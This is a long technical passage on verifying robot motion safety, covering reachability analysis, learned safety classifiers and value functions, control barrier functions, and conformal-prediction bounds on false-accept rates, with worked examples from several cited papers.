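Let g(x) be the signed distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle, which is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it. With no disturbance, the safety value function is

V(x) = max over u(·) of min over t ≥ 0 of g(ξ(t; x, u))

Here ξ(t; x, u) is the state at time t if the robot starts from x and applies the controls u. The inner minimum is the robot's closest approach to an obstacle along one possible future, and the outer maximum is the largest value of this closest approach over all possible futures. If V(x) is positive, the robot can avoid every obstacle forever, and if it is negative, the robot is in an inevitable collision state.

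For the vehicle and the wall, the best control is full braking, so V = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance, v the speed and a the maximum deceleration. With a = 3 m/s² and a distance of 5 metres, V is 3.5 metres at 3 m/s and −1 metre at 6 m/s, because at the higher speed the vehicle would need one more metre to stop. If the minimum covered only the first second, V at 6 m/s would be +0.5 metres, and the state would wrongly be classified as safe, as it would be by a check with too short a horizon.

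To include disturbances, the formula also takes a minimum over w, so that V covers the worst case. In the usual version, the disturbance at each instant can depend on the control applied at that instant. Computing V this way is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, after the equation that V satisfies.

The standard solver divides the range of each state variable into a grid and works backwards in short time steps Δt. Without disturbances, each step updates every grid point by

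V_new(x) = min { g(x), max over u of V_old(x + f(x, u)Δt) }

The control usually moves the robot to a state between grid points, so the solver has to interpolate from the surrounding values and therefore needs values throughout the state space. A grid with N points per variable has Nⁿ points for n variables. With 121 points per variable, that is 14,641 points for two variables, 214 million for four and 3.1 trillion for six.

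*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2018) reports solver times for grids of this resolution. The solver took 20 seconds for a point moving in a plane, which has two state variables, and three days for a simple vehicle with four. That is about 13,000 times as long, close to the growth in the number of grid points. At the same rate, six variables would take more than a century. Coarser grids reduce the time, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes to compute.

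### Learning the controls instead of the values

Rubies-Royo and colleagues avoid the grid by learning which control to apply. Their method works for control-affine systems, in which each control input affects the motion in proportion to its size. The best value of each input in these systems is always at one end of its allowed range, so choosing it is a binary classification problem.

The program works backwards from the end of the horizon. At each time step, it samples states and tries both extremes of each input. It simulates the rest of the motion with the classifiers already trained for later times and records which extreme gave the better outcome. It then trains one classifier per input on those records. For the vehicle with four state variables, this took 30 minutes instead of three days. For the point in a plane, it took ten minutes and the grid solver took 20 seconds, so the method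 is useful only when there are more variables.

When a program learns the controls, it can judge a state by simulating the motion under them. If that motion avoids every obstacle, the learned controls are safe from that state, so a safe control exists. A badly trained classifier can therefore make the estimated safe set too small but never too large, a guarantee that a network trained to output V does not have. This holds if the model has no disturbance or the worst disturbance is known. If the program must also learn the disturbance, it may learn one that is too weak, and the estimated safe set may then be too large.

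### Neural control barrier functions

A value function shows whether escape is possible, but a controller also needs to know how much freedom it has before it must act. A control barrier function h is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, and it comes with a condition on the control u:

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge of the set, but not at all at the edge, where h is zero. If every state in the set has an allowed control that satisfies the condition, a robot that always uses such a control never leaves the set.

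For the vehicle, h = d − v²/(2a) is a suitable choice. With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 3 m/s, the condition has these effects:

| Distance to wall | h | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 3 m | Hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 2.5 m | 1 m | Brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 1.5 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 3 m/s² |

A program called a safety filter checks the condition at every control step. It passes on the controller's command unchanged if the command satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. For control-affine systems, the condition is linear in u, so the filter can find that command quickly. Like action projection, the filter corrects the controller instead of stopping it, but it evaluates the condition only at the current instant, without simulating the future.

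h is often hard to find. Engineers can write down a formula for a vehicle facing a wall, but rarely for a robot with complicated dynamics among many obstacles. A neural control barrier function is a network trained to serve as h, sometimes with V as its target. Its gradient must be accurate as well as its sign, because a wrong gradient may make the filter require the wrong manoeuvre even when the sign is right. Derajić calls such networks barrier candidates, since training at sampled states cannot show that the condition holds between those states.

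### Why a longer horizon does not slow the query

For a network of a given size, a longer prediction horizon adds no computation per query, because the horizon matters only when the oracle produces the labels. In tests by Bortolussi and colleagues, a query took 2.1 milliseconds for both the water tanks, with a horizon of 1, and the artificial pancreas, with a horizon of 240. The helicopter took longest, although its horizon was only 5, because the flagging rule had to search more held-out examples.

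The extra work for a longer horizon therefore comes during preparation. The oracle has to relabel its examples, because a state that is safe for one second may not be safe for two. Each label also takes longer to produce. The new labels are usually harder to learn, too. Small differences between starting states have more time to grow, so safe and unsafe states may lie closer together.

Some learned checks take longer at run time when the horizon grows. Rubies-Royo and colleagues judge a state by simulating the whole motion, so their query time rises with the number of time steps. A plan classifier also needs more inputs for a longer plan, but this adds little computation if only the first layer of the network grows.

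### New obstacles, retrained controllers and longer plans

A network's usefulness in practice depends largely on whether it still works after something changes. The table applies to a network that does not receive the obstacles as an input and a value function that has no time limit.

| Network | New obstacle | Retrained controller | Longer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan classifier | Needs new labels | Labels stay correct, but the new plans may be unfamiliar | Needs new labels and more inputs |
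| State classifier for one controller | Needs new labels | Needs new labels | Unaffected, unless it must also look further ahead |
| Safety value function | Needs a new solution | Unaffected | Unaffected, but each added state needs a query |
| Neural control barrier function | Needs a new function | Unaffected, though the filter may intervene more or less | Unaffected |

The state classifier fails most easily because its labels describe what one particular controller would do. If engineers retrain that controller every week, they have to rerun the oracle every week too. Phan and colleagues partly remedy this by giving the network the system's parameters as additional inputs. Their classifier for the spiking neuron was 99.8% accurate with one varying parameter and still 97.8% accurate with five, using the same number of training samples. This might work for a controller with a few adjustable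 gains, but a neural controller has thousands or millions of weights.

Retraining the controller affects a plan classifier less, because the same plan leads to the same motion whichever controller proposed it. But the retrained controller may propose plans unlike any in the classifier's training set, and the classifier's measured error rate may then no longer apply.

The value function and the barrier function do not depend on the controller or its plan, so they suit robots whose learned controllers change often. But they do not evaluate a plan as a whole. An engineer can test a plan by computing V at each predicted state along it, or use V to constrain the plan's last state. Both approaches require predicting where the plan leads.

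A new obstacle affects all four networks. Engineers can add an obstacle's position as an input, but a robot in a warehouse or kitchen may face any number of obstacles in any arrangement.

### Safety functions for newly seen obstacles

Derajić's dissertation, completed in October 2026, addresses this for robots that discover obstacles through their own sensors. In most of its methods, a grid solver first computes value functions for many sample surroundings. A network then learns to predict these values from the obstacles the robot has detected, so the robot never has to run the solver.

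To keep queries fast, the designs for mapped surroundings use a hypernetwork, which takes a local map of distances to obstacles and outputs the weights of a second, compact network. The compact network takes a robot state and returns a safety value. A controller may need values and gradients hundreds of times a second, but only the compact network has to run that often. The hypernetwork runs again when a new map arrives.

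Most of Derajić's designs learn only part of the value. The minimum in the definition of V includes the present moment, so V can never exceed the current distance g. The network can therefore take the form

V̂(x) = g(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0

The robot computes g directly from its map, and the network supplies only the correction r. For the vehicle and the wall, g is the distance d and r is the braking distance v²/(2a). However badly the network performs, V̂ is never positive inside a mapped obstacle. But if r is too small, V̂ can still be positive in an inevitable collision state. With r = 0, for example, a vehicle 5 metres from the wall at 6 m/s would get a value of +5 metres instead of −1.

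Derajić handles moving obstacles in two ways. One method gives the network a forecast of where the obstacles will be. The other trains a network for one robot and one obstacle, using their relative position and motion. It then combines the network's outputs for all nearby obstacles. This works for any number of obstacles, but the combination can miss some dangers. For example, a robot may be able to avoid one person by turning left or another by turning right, but not both.

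The last method trains without the grid solver. Like Rubies-Royo and colleagues, Derajić uses the fact that the best control lies at an extreme of the allowed range. A graphics processor searches many sequences of extreme controls from each sampled state, and the best result becomes the label. If the search misses the best sequence, the label underestimates the value and is too cautious. If the search doesn't look far enough ahead, it may miss a later collision and overestimate the value. This method produced barrier candidates for systems with up to 13 state variables, about twice the limit of the grid solver.

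In simulation and on real ground robots and drones, Derajić's learned functions avoided collisions better than methods based on distance alone or on hand-designed safety functions. The advantage was greatest when the planning horizon was short and when obstacles moved. With stationary obstacles, planning with the learned function took about as long as with the alternatives. For the largest systems, no exact value function exists for comparison, so Derajić tested the networks by simulating the robots with the safety filter on. Such tests can expose an unsafe candidate, but they cover only the starting states and motions that the experimenter tries.

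## How far a learned verdict can be trusted

Suppose a robot checks 20 plans a second, 1% of the plans are unsafe, and its classifier catches 99% of the unsafe ones. Of the 72,000 plans the robot checks in an hour, about 720 are unsafe, and the classifier accepts about seven of those. If it also accepts 99% of the safe plans, its accuracy is 99%. A program that accepts every plan is also 99% accurate, but it accepts all 720 unsafe ones.

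When unsafe plans are rare, accuracy is almost useless as a measure of safety. A better measure is the false-accept rate, the share of unsafe plans that pass. Conformal prediction, which neural predictive monitoring uses to flag doubtful verdicts, can also bound this rate.

### A threshold with a bounded error rate

High scores mean danger, and the robot rejects a plan whose score reaches the threshold θ. To choose θ, the engineer does the following:

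1. Collect n unsafe plans that played no part in training, drawn in the same way as the plans the robot will meet. These form the calibration set.
2. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_n.
3. Choose a tolerable false-accept rate α, and let k be α(n + 1) rounded down.
4. Set θ = s_k.

A new unsafe plan passes only if its score is below s_k. Imagine adding that score to the sorted list. If the new plan came from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, and it passes only from one of the lowest k. Therefore

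P(a new unsafe plan passes) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α

This method is called split conformal prediction because the engineer splits the calibration examples from the training examples. It assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The bound holds however bad the network is, though a bad network will refuse many safe plans.

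Cairoli and colleagues call calibration on unsafe examples alone "label-conditional". Ordinary calibration uses safe and unsafe examples together and bounds the overall error rate. If 1% of plans are unsafe, a check could pass every unsafe plan and still meet a 1% bound on that rate.

Since k has to be at least 1, the method needs n ≥ 1/α − 1. For a bound of 0.1%, that is 999 unsafe examples. With 998, k is zero, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to reject everything. With 999, θ is the lowest score in the calibration set, so a single outlier can make the check too strict to be useful. If the network gave one of the unsafe plans a score of 0.02, the robot would have to refuse every plan that scored 0.02 or more, including safe ones. With 9,999 examples, θ would be the tenth-lowest score, and one outlier would matter much less.

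The probability in the formula is also an average over possible calibration sets, but the engineer has only one, which may be unrepresentative. With 999 examples and θ set to the lowest score, the true false-accept rate exceeds 0.1% for about 37% of calibration sets and exceeds 0.3% for about 5% of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the engineer needs about three times as many examples.

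| Bound on false accepts | Unsafe examples, average bound | Unsafe examples, 95% confidence | Plans to label for the average bound, if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 999,900 |

dReal took 0.9 seconds per label for the cruise controller, and at that rate 99,900 labels take about 25 hours. Running the equations backwards from unsafe states, as Phan and colleagues did for training, would produce unsafe examples faster. But the mix of unsafe examples would differ from the mix the robot encounters, so the bound would not apply to the robot in operation.

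### What the bound leaves open

A false-accept rate of 0.1% is an average over all unsafe plans, and the misses may all occur in the same place. Suppose one unsafe plan in a thousand would take the arm through a glass shelf, and the classifier accepts all of these but no other unsafe plans. The 0.1% bound still holds, but the robot breaks the shelf whenever a plan leads there. More calibration examples make the average more certain, but they don't guarantee safety in the robot's current state. An engineer can calibrate separately for each room or task, but then each group needs its own 999 unsafe examples.

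The bound doesn't cover a whole run either. With 720 unsafe plans an hour, a false-accept rate of 0.1% means 0.72 false accepts an hour on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in an hour would be 51%. In practice they probably come in bursts, because plans made 50 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, and a network that passes one is likely to pass the next. The average number per hour stays the same, but bursts are more dangerous because after a single false accept, the next check may catch the problem while the robot can still stop.

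The same dependence affects calibration. Cairoli and colleagues point out that sequential observations, unlike independent ones, are not exchangeable. A set of 999 unsafe plans taken from ten recorded runs may be worth little more than ten independent examples. Taking one plan per run avoids this problem but requires many more runs. Conformal prediction has also been adapted for sequential data.

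The bound applies to the plans that the oracle labels unsafe, and a cautious oracle also gives that label to some safe plans. If only half of the labelled plans are dangerous, a 0.1% bound over all of them allows up to 0.2% of the dangerous ones to pass. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the true figure is probably lower, because dangerous plans tend to lie further from the boundary, where a reasonable network gives higher scores.

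### A planner that searches for accepted plans

So far the controller has proposed one plan at a time without regard to the check. Many planners instead generate dozens of candidates, discard those that the check rejects and execute the best of the rest. The hardest case for a learned check is a situation in which no candidate is safe, perhaps because a person has just stepped in front of the robot. Suppose there are 50 candidates, all unsafe, and each independently has a 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

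1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

In cycles where the robot should carry out its fallback, it executes an unsafe plan 39% of the time, even though the classifier catches 99% of unsafe plans, as its designers promised. Cutting the false-accept rate from 1% to 0.1% still leaves the figure at almost 5%.

The 39% figure assumes that the classifier's errors are independent across candidates. If the candidates are nearly identical, the classifier tends to pass all of them or none, and the chance stays close to 1%. If its errors never coincide, the chance rises to 50%.

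The conformal bound fails here because selection breaks exchangeability. The calibration set contains ordinary unsafe plans, whereas the robot executes a plan that the planner selected for its low score. That plan is therefore not equally likely to take any place in the sorted list of scores, and it takes one of the lowest places far too often.

A planner that follows the classifier's gradient is even worse. Shen and Chou's planner adjusts a plan to shrink its reachable set, which makes the plan safer within the model because that set is sound. Adjusting a plan to improve a learned score may only find an input that fools the network. Counting candidates no longer helps, because the search moves toward the classifier's mistakes rather than finding them by chance.

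Even if the robot checks only one plan per cycle, the chance of accepting an unsafe plan grows with each retry. A robot that stands still and requests a new plan five times a second makes 50 attempts in ten seconds. If all 50 plans are unsafe and the errors are independent, it again has a 39% chance of accepting at least one. Limiting retries would reduce this risk, and so would requiring several acceptances in a row before the robot starts moving, provided the errors don't come in bursts.

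One statistical fix is to divide the permitted error among the candidates. If the chance that any of 50 unsafe candidates passes must stay below 0.1%, the engineer sets α to 0.002% for each. This works whether or not the errors are independent, but it needs 49,999 unsafe calibration examples. It also assumes that each candidate, taken alone, resembles those examples, so it doesn't protect against a gradient search.

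A better fix, where practical, is to calibrate on whole planning situations. In each situation, the planner generates its 50 candidates, the oracle labels them all, and the engineer records the lowest score among the unsafe ones. The engineer then uses these lowest scores to set θ in the usual way. The bound now applies to the event that matters, which is at least one unsafe candidate passing. This calibration needs 999 situations that contain an unsafe candidate. The bound also covers a planner that follows the gradient, as long as the threshold doesn't affect how the planner generates candidates. Any change to the planner requires a new calibration.

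Cairoli and colleagues also describe a correction for inputs that follow a different distribution at run time than in calibration. It gives more weight to the calibration examples that are more common under the new distribution. To use it here, the engineer would have to know how the search changes the distribution of plans. No weighting can correct for the search finding a kind of plan that the calibration set doesn't contain.

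The remaining options are to formally check whichever plan the classifier accepts, or to prove that the classifier rejects every unsafe plan the search could find.

### Verifying the monitor network

Yel, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Assured runtime monitoring and planning*, used proof to check learned verdicts for drones. Yel (2023), in *Safe and Generalizable Autonomy under Uncertainty*, describes this approach as using networks to imitate the decisions of reachability analysis and verification tools to ensure safety. According to Cairoli and colleagues, the tools identify input regions where a network might miss a danger.

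The vehicle facing a wall shows what such a proof involves. Take all states with a distance between 4 and 5 metres and a speed between 6 and 6.5 m/s. With brakes of 3 m/s², the vehicle needs at least 6 metres to stop from any of them, so they are all unsafe. A tool such as CROWN can then compute a lower bound on the classifier's score over the whole box:

- If the lower bound is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the classifier rejects every state in the box, including those that nobody ever sampled.
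- If the lower bound is 0.4, either the classifier really does pass some unsafe state or the bound is loose. The tool can split the box and try again.
- If the box contains both safe and unsafe states, the tool has to split it until the mixed part is small. The robot can simply reject whatever remains unproven.

For networks with sigmoid activations, a reachability tool can do the whole job. Verisig, a tool by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, exploits the fact that the sigmoid σ solves a simple differential equation. If y starts at ½ and follows

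y′ = z · y(1 − y)

for one unit of time, it ends at σ(z). A neuron with input z therefore behaves like a small physical system, and a tool that encloses the future states of physical systems can enclose the neuron's output in the same way. Ivanov and colleagues built Verisig for networks that control a machine, but the trick works equally well on a network that monitors one.

A successful proof of this kind shows that, for every input in a given region, the network rejects whatever the reachability analysis would reject. The guarantee is not probabilistic and does not depend on where the inputs come from, so no amount of searching by a planner in that region will find a plan that the network accepts but the analysis would reject. The proof is completed in advance, so each run-time check still takes only one pass through the network. The guarantee does depend on the analysis's model and assumed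 disturbance bounds, so it would not hold in wind stronger than the analysis allowed for.

Scaling is difficult because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for a grid solver. Clever splitting reduces the number of boxes considerably, but a plan of 112 numbers probably still has too many inputs. Cairoli and colleagues add that Yel's approach supports only deterministic networks with sigmoid activations. That limit comes from the verification algorithms rather than the underlying idea, and bounds like CROWN's cover other activation functions.

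### Adding a margin to learned reachable sets

*Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Kwon, Michaux and colleagues, 2024) presents CROWS, a planner for a seven-joint arm. Like ARMTD, CROWS chooses its plans from a parameterised family. Its trained network predicts spheres instead of a verdict. For each short time interval, the network gives the centre and radius of a sphere around each joint that should contain the joint throughout the interval. The planner then builds further spheres along the links and computes their exact distance to the obstacles.

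This division of labour has two advantages over a classifier. The network never receives the obstacles as input, so it does not need retraining for new ones. Its errors are measured in centimetres, so the program can compensate for them with a margin.

Conformal prediction sets that margin. The training targets come from SPARROWS, a formal method whose spheres provably enclose the arm. If the true sphere has centre c and radius r, and the network predicts ĉ and r̂, the smallest margin that makes the predicted sphere enclose the true one is

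δ = max(‖c − ĉ‖ + r − r̂, 0)

For example, if the prediction is 0.5 centimetres off centre and its radius is 0.1 centimetres too small, the margin has to be 0.6 centimetres. Kwon and colleagues computed δ for 100,000 calibration examples and took the 99.9th percentile for each joint. The margins ranged from 0.05 centimetres near the base to 0.75 near the hand. (The same paper reports a mean error of 0.87 centimetres in the predicted centres, which is hard to square with margins this small.)

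Each enlarged sphere encloses the true one with a probability of about 99.9%. Kwon and colleagues state this probability for their particular calibration set rather than as an average over possible sets, and with 100,000 examples, chance differences between sets hardly matter. For all the joints together, they raise the probability to the eighth power, which gives roughly 99%. This assumes that the joints' errors are independent, but subtracting the sum of the eight error rates from 100% gives almost the same figure without that assumption.

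The 99% applies to one time interval, though, and ARMTD divides each plan into 100. An error rate of nearly 1% per interval could add up to almost 100% for the plan, and the theorem would then guarantee almost nothing about the motion as a whole. The real risk is surely much smaller, because errors in neighbouring intervals tend to occur together, and a true sphere that extends a millimetre beyond the predicted one causes a collision only if an obstacle is in that extra millimetre.

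CROWS also searches for plans that pass a learned check. The calibration examples are independent draws, but at run time an optimiser picks the plan that gets closest to the goal while keeping the predicted spheres clear of the obstacles. In a tight space, the optimiser will favour plans for which the spheres are slightly too small, and the theorem doesn't account for this selection.

In simulation, the arm had no collisions in 300 scenes with randomly placed boxes or in 14 scenes modelled on a household. That many trials cannot rule out a collision rate of about 1% per scene. Several other planners collided often. TrajOpt, a widely used optimiser, did so in 67 of the 100 scenes with ten boxes. But the comparison with SPARROWS is the more telling one:

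| Boxes | Planning time, CROWS | Planning time, SPARROWS | Scenes solved, CROWS | Scenes solved, SPARROWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 s | 0.16 s | 87 | 87 |
| 20 | 0.16 s | 0.18 s | 58 | 62 |
| 40 | 0.21 s | 0.24 s | 37 | 40 |

The learned version planned about 12% faster on average, but it solved slightly fewer scenes and replaced a proof of safety with a probability. That looks like a poor trade-off for this arm. The approach would make more sense for a robot whose formal computation misses its deadline. Kwon and colleagues mention humanoids as a next step.

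### Certifying a value function before and during the run

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) certify a learned safety value function in two stages. They test it on a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables for the drones' positions and velocities in three dimensions. One drone has to overtake the other and reach a gate first, without touching the gate or entering the downwash below its opponent. The value function, which comes with a learned policy, is positive if the drone can get ahead within a fixed number of steps without breaking a constraint.

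The first stage produces a global certificate and runs mostly offline:

1. Draw N pairs of starting states that lie close together.
2. Fly both members of each pair in simulation with the same commands, and record how far apart they are at each step.
3. Take the largest separation at each step as a bound.
4. To certify a new state, simulate the learned policy from it and reduce every safety margin by as much as that separation could cost. If the flight still succeeds, certify the state.

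The number of pairs comes from scenario optimisation, a theory of how well a solution that satisfies N random constraints will satisfy the next one:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Here ε is the permitted error rate, β the chance that the sample misleads, and d the number of unknowns in the optimisation. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and one unknown, N is about 158. The resulting guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence,

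P(the state is unsafe and the certificate covers it) ≤ 0.1

The 10% bound is weaker than it looks because it limits a share of all sampled states, not of the unsafe ones. If only one sampled state in ten were unsafe, the certificate could cover every unsafe state and still satisfy the bound. The proof also bounds the separation at each step individually, then uses the bounds for all steps together. Treating the 30 steps of a simulated flight as 30 unknowns would make the argument tight and, by the same formula, require about 740 pairs. That seems practical, since the original calculation took less than a second.

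The second stage tries to certify more states while the drone flies. If the drone is outside the certified region, the program finds the nearest point on the region's boundary and draws a ball around it. It then simulates the learned policy from 158 random states in the ball. If any flight fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and tries again with new samples. Once every flight in a batch succeeds, it certifies the ball. As before, the guarantee is that at most 10% of the states in the ball fail, with 99.9% confidence.

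Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee applies only to the last batch, not to the repeated shrinking that led to it. The gap is probably small, because a ball in which 10% of states fail would pass a batch of 158 only about six times in a hundred million. Even a hundred attempts would rarely certify such a ball.

More seriously, as they also state, both bounds apply to states drawn at random during verification, not to the states the drone visits in flight. The ball straddles the boundary of the certified region, and the program uses the ball only when the drone is on the outer side. If the outer side is half of the ball and contains all the failures, the failure rate there could be 20%.

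When neither certificate covers the current state, a planner tries to steer the drone back to a certified region, but it isn't guaranteed to get there. This planner was active in 38% of steps across 50 simulated flights. In a comparison from 500 starting states, Smith and colleagues' full system won safely more often than any of the several alternatives they tested, including the learned policy alone.

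The system isn't yet fast enough to use in flight. The drone's control step is 100 milliseconds, and a full calculation took 126 milliseconds on average on a desktop graphics card, with a standard deviation of 143 milliseconds. Much of that time went into recomputing the global certificate as the opponent moved. With enough memory, a program could compute the certificate in advance for all 12 variables and look it up in flight.

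### Choosing the calibration examples

Bortolussi and colleagues used active learning to improve their monitor. Choosing calibration examples the same way could reduce the number of labels needed, but each choice of state would then depend on earlier results, so the examples would no longer be exchangeable and the usual bounds wouldn't apply.

*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) builds on an algorithm that avoids this problem. The original Pick-to-Learn starts with a large pool of labelled examples. It trains the model on the example it gets most wrong, then on the one the new model gets most wrong, and so on until the model does well on all the rest. If 50 examples out of 4,000 are enough, the other 3,950 have served as a test that the model passed. The error bound therefore depends on how few examples the algorithm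 had to pick.

When labels take a lot of computation to produce, the program doesn't know the errors in the pool and so can't look for the worst one. Deglurkar and colleagues replace the true error with an estimate, which is highest where the predicted value is close to zero. They correct the estimate using conformal prediction and a separate set of about 100 labelled states. The program picks the state with the highest corrected estimate, simulates a flight from it to get the label, updates the model and repeats. It stops when the corrected estimate is low for every state left in the pool.

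The final guarantee is that, with a confidence of about 90%,

P(the model gets the sign of the value wrong) ≤ ε̄ + α + ε_α

where ε̄ is the Pick-to-Learn bound and the other two terms are the error rate and tolerance of the conformal step. Unlike a bound on false accepts, this one counts both kinds of error, over states drawn uniformly from the part of the state space under study.

Deglurkar and colleagues tested the method on the drone race, letting two, three or four of the 12 state variables vary and fixing the rest. The total bound was about 10% with two variables, 17% with three and 21% with four. Most of it comes from the conformal step, which accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points with two variables and 20 of the 21 with four. Picking better examples can therefore hardly improve the bound. When the program picked states at random, it needed about as many labels and got about the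 same guarantee, but the resulting sets tended to be less accurate.

Two earlier methods by Lin and Bansal keep the learned value function and only move the threshold. They bound only the share of unsafe states in the accepted set. In their better settings these bounds were between 0.3% and 5%, though the tightest needed the most samples. Moving the threshold can't fix a set with the wrong shape. Deglurkar and colleagues' method could redraw the boundary, so it did better in a part of the state space that the original training had rarely covered.

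The proof assumes that the calibration set is independent of the model, but the program uses the same set in every round to decide what the model learns next. Deglurkar and colleagues consider the resulting dependence weak, based on their experiments. Drawing a new calibration set in every round would remove it but use up the labels that the method is meant to save.

They also note that conformal theory requires the same number of calibration examples however many state variables there are, even though the examples are meant to capture the model's error. This is because the theory guarantees only an average error rate. A network that performs poorly with many variables needs no more calibration examples than a good one, but its threshold is more cautious, so it rejects more safe plans.

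## When the model, the sensors or the obstacle forecast are wrong

A reachability check is sound only if the dynamics f, the disturbance bound W, the starting set X₀ and the unsafe set Λ are correct. A learned safety classifier has the same weakness, because the oracle that labelled its training examples used the same kinds of input. If the oracle computed those labels for dry tyres, the network learns which plans are safe on dry tyres. Conformal prediction doesn't correct this, because it only limits how often the network accepts plans that the oracle would reject.

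The reachability check is easier to repair than a classifier because it can use a larger W from the next cycle onward. A classifier usually needs new labels and retraining.

### Choosing a disturbance bound

Suppose a vehicle is driving toward a wall at speed v. Its brakes can slow it by 3 m/s², but a slope or gust pushes it forward with an acceleration of up to δ. In the worst case, it needs a distance of v²/(2(3 − δ)) to stop. From 3 m/s, that is 1.5 metres with no disturbance, 2.25 metres with δ = 1 m/s² and 4.5 metres with δ = 2 m/s². If the engineer assumes δ is 1 m/s² when it is actually 2 m/s², the check can approve a plan that needs twice the available distance. If the engineer cautiously assumes 3 m/s², the disturbance cancels the brakes, and the check must reject every plan that drives toward the wall, however far away the wall is.

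A safety filter can fail if it ignores even a small disturbance. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a simulated point moving along a line, with a disturbance of at most 8% of its strongest control input. A filter that ignored the disturbance let the point leave the safe set. Another filter estimated the disturbance as the point moved, allowed for error in that estimate and kept the point inside the set.

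The engineer faces the same choice in setting a bound on tracking error, the distance between the planned motion and the actual one. A robot 50 centimetres wide that strays up to 5 centimetres to either side needs a 60-centimetre gap. If the engineer cautiously sets the bound at 20 centimetres, the safety check requires a 90-centimetre gap and the robot will not go through an 80-centimetre doorway. If the bound is too small, the robot may scrape the door frame while following an approved plan. The racing car's simulated collisions came from a similar error, a mismatch in tyre friction.

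Engineers can set these bounds from measurements. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, start with an existing model and look for small uncertainty sets that explain every recorded run. In the version that suits a reachability check, each measured output has to lie inside the model's reachable set for that moment. On average, the share of new runs that the result covers is at least

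1 − d/(n + 1)

where n is the number of recorded runs and d is the number of scale factors that the program adjusts. For a large industrial arm, with d = 7 and 200 recordings of five steps each, the formula gives about 97%. In tests, the sets covered about 98% of new recordings.

Keeping 98% of motions inside the computed set is a good fit for a model but a weak basis for a safety proof. An arm that started five motions a second would leave the set about every ten seconds. Most of these motions would not hit anything, but the proof would not cover them. Raising the guaranteed average to 99.9% would take 6,999 recordings. The guarantee also requires the arm to keep working under the conditions of the recordings, so it no longer holds if the arm picks up a heavier load.

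### Reachable sets without a model

Sometimes the engineer has no equations for the robot. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, compute reachable sets from recorded states and actions instead. At each step of a plan, their program fits a linear model M to the recordings, centred on the planned state and action. It then updates the set by

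X_k = M X_{k−1} ⊕ W ⊕ Z_L ⊕ Z_ε

In simplified notation, this has the same form as ordinary set propagation, but the error term has three parts. W bounds the noise, Z_L covers the largest mismatch between the linear model and the recorded points, and Z_ε covers what might happen between those points. In each state variable, Z_ε extends Lr/2 to either side, where L bounds how fast the dynamics can change and r is the greatest possible distance to the nearest recorded point.

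If a plan's sets touch an obstacle, the program adjusts the actions until they no longer do. If it runs out of time, the robot falls back on its last safe plan. Selim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, each with a network trained by reinforcement learning:

| Robot | Collisions, network alone | Collisions, with the check | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot | 48% | 0% | 50 ms |
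| Quadrotor | 59% | 0% | 60 ms |
| Point mass | 11.4% | 0% | 30 ms |
| Hexarotor in wind | 63% | 0% | 72 ms |

The first two robots chose a new action every 100 milliseconds, so the average check finished in time.

The proof assumes that W, L and r are correct, which is hard to establish. Selim and colleagues recorded only 500 time steps for each robot. The point mass has four state variables and two control inputs, so 500 samples spread over these six dimensions amount to fewer than three values per dimension. The program also estimates L from the recordings, so it can miss an abrupt change between samples, such as a tyre losing its grip at a certain speed. Selim and colleagues found 500 steps sufficient in their tests but do not determine how many a guarantee would need.

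The hexarotor's data was recorded in a wind of constant speed and direction. The test therefore shows that the method can learn a steady wind, but not what happens when the wind changes after the recording. The proof also assumes stationary obstacles and perfect sensing.

### Errors in the estimated state

Suppose the vehicle's sensors report a wall 2 metres away and a speed of 3 m/s. At that speed the vehicle needs 1.5 metres to stop, so the safety value is +0.5 metres. If the wall is really 1.7 metres away and the speed is 3.2 m/s, the vehicle needs 1.71 metres to stop and is already in an inevitable collision state. A perfectly trained value network would still return +0.5, because that is correct for the readings it received.

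A reachability check allows for such errors through its starting set X₀. For a classifier, the engineer can use a tool such as CROWN to bound the score over the same set, or require a safety margin large enough to cover the error.

Enlarging X₀ is enough if the robot follows a fixed sequence of commands. If a controller reacts to the estimated state, though, each new estimation error also produces a wrong command. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, include this effect by writing the motion as

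ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), w)

where π is the controller and e is the estimation error. They then compute a safety value function as if an opponent chose both e and w at every moment to cause a collision.

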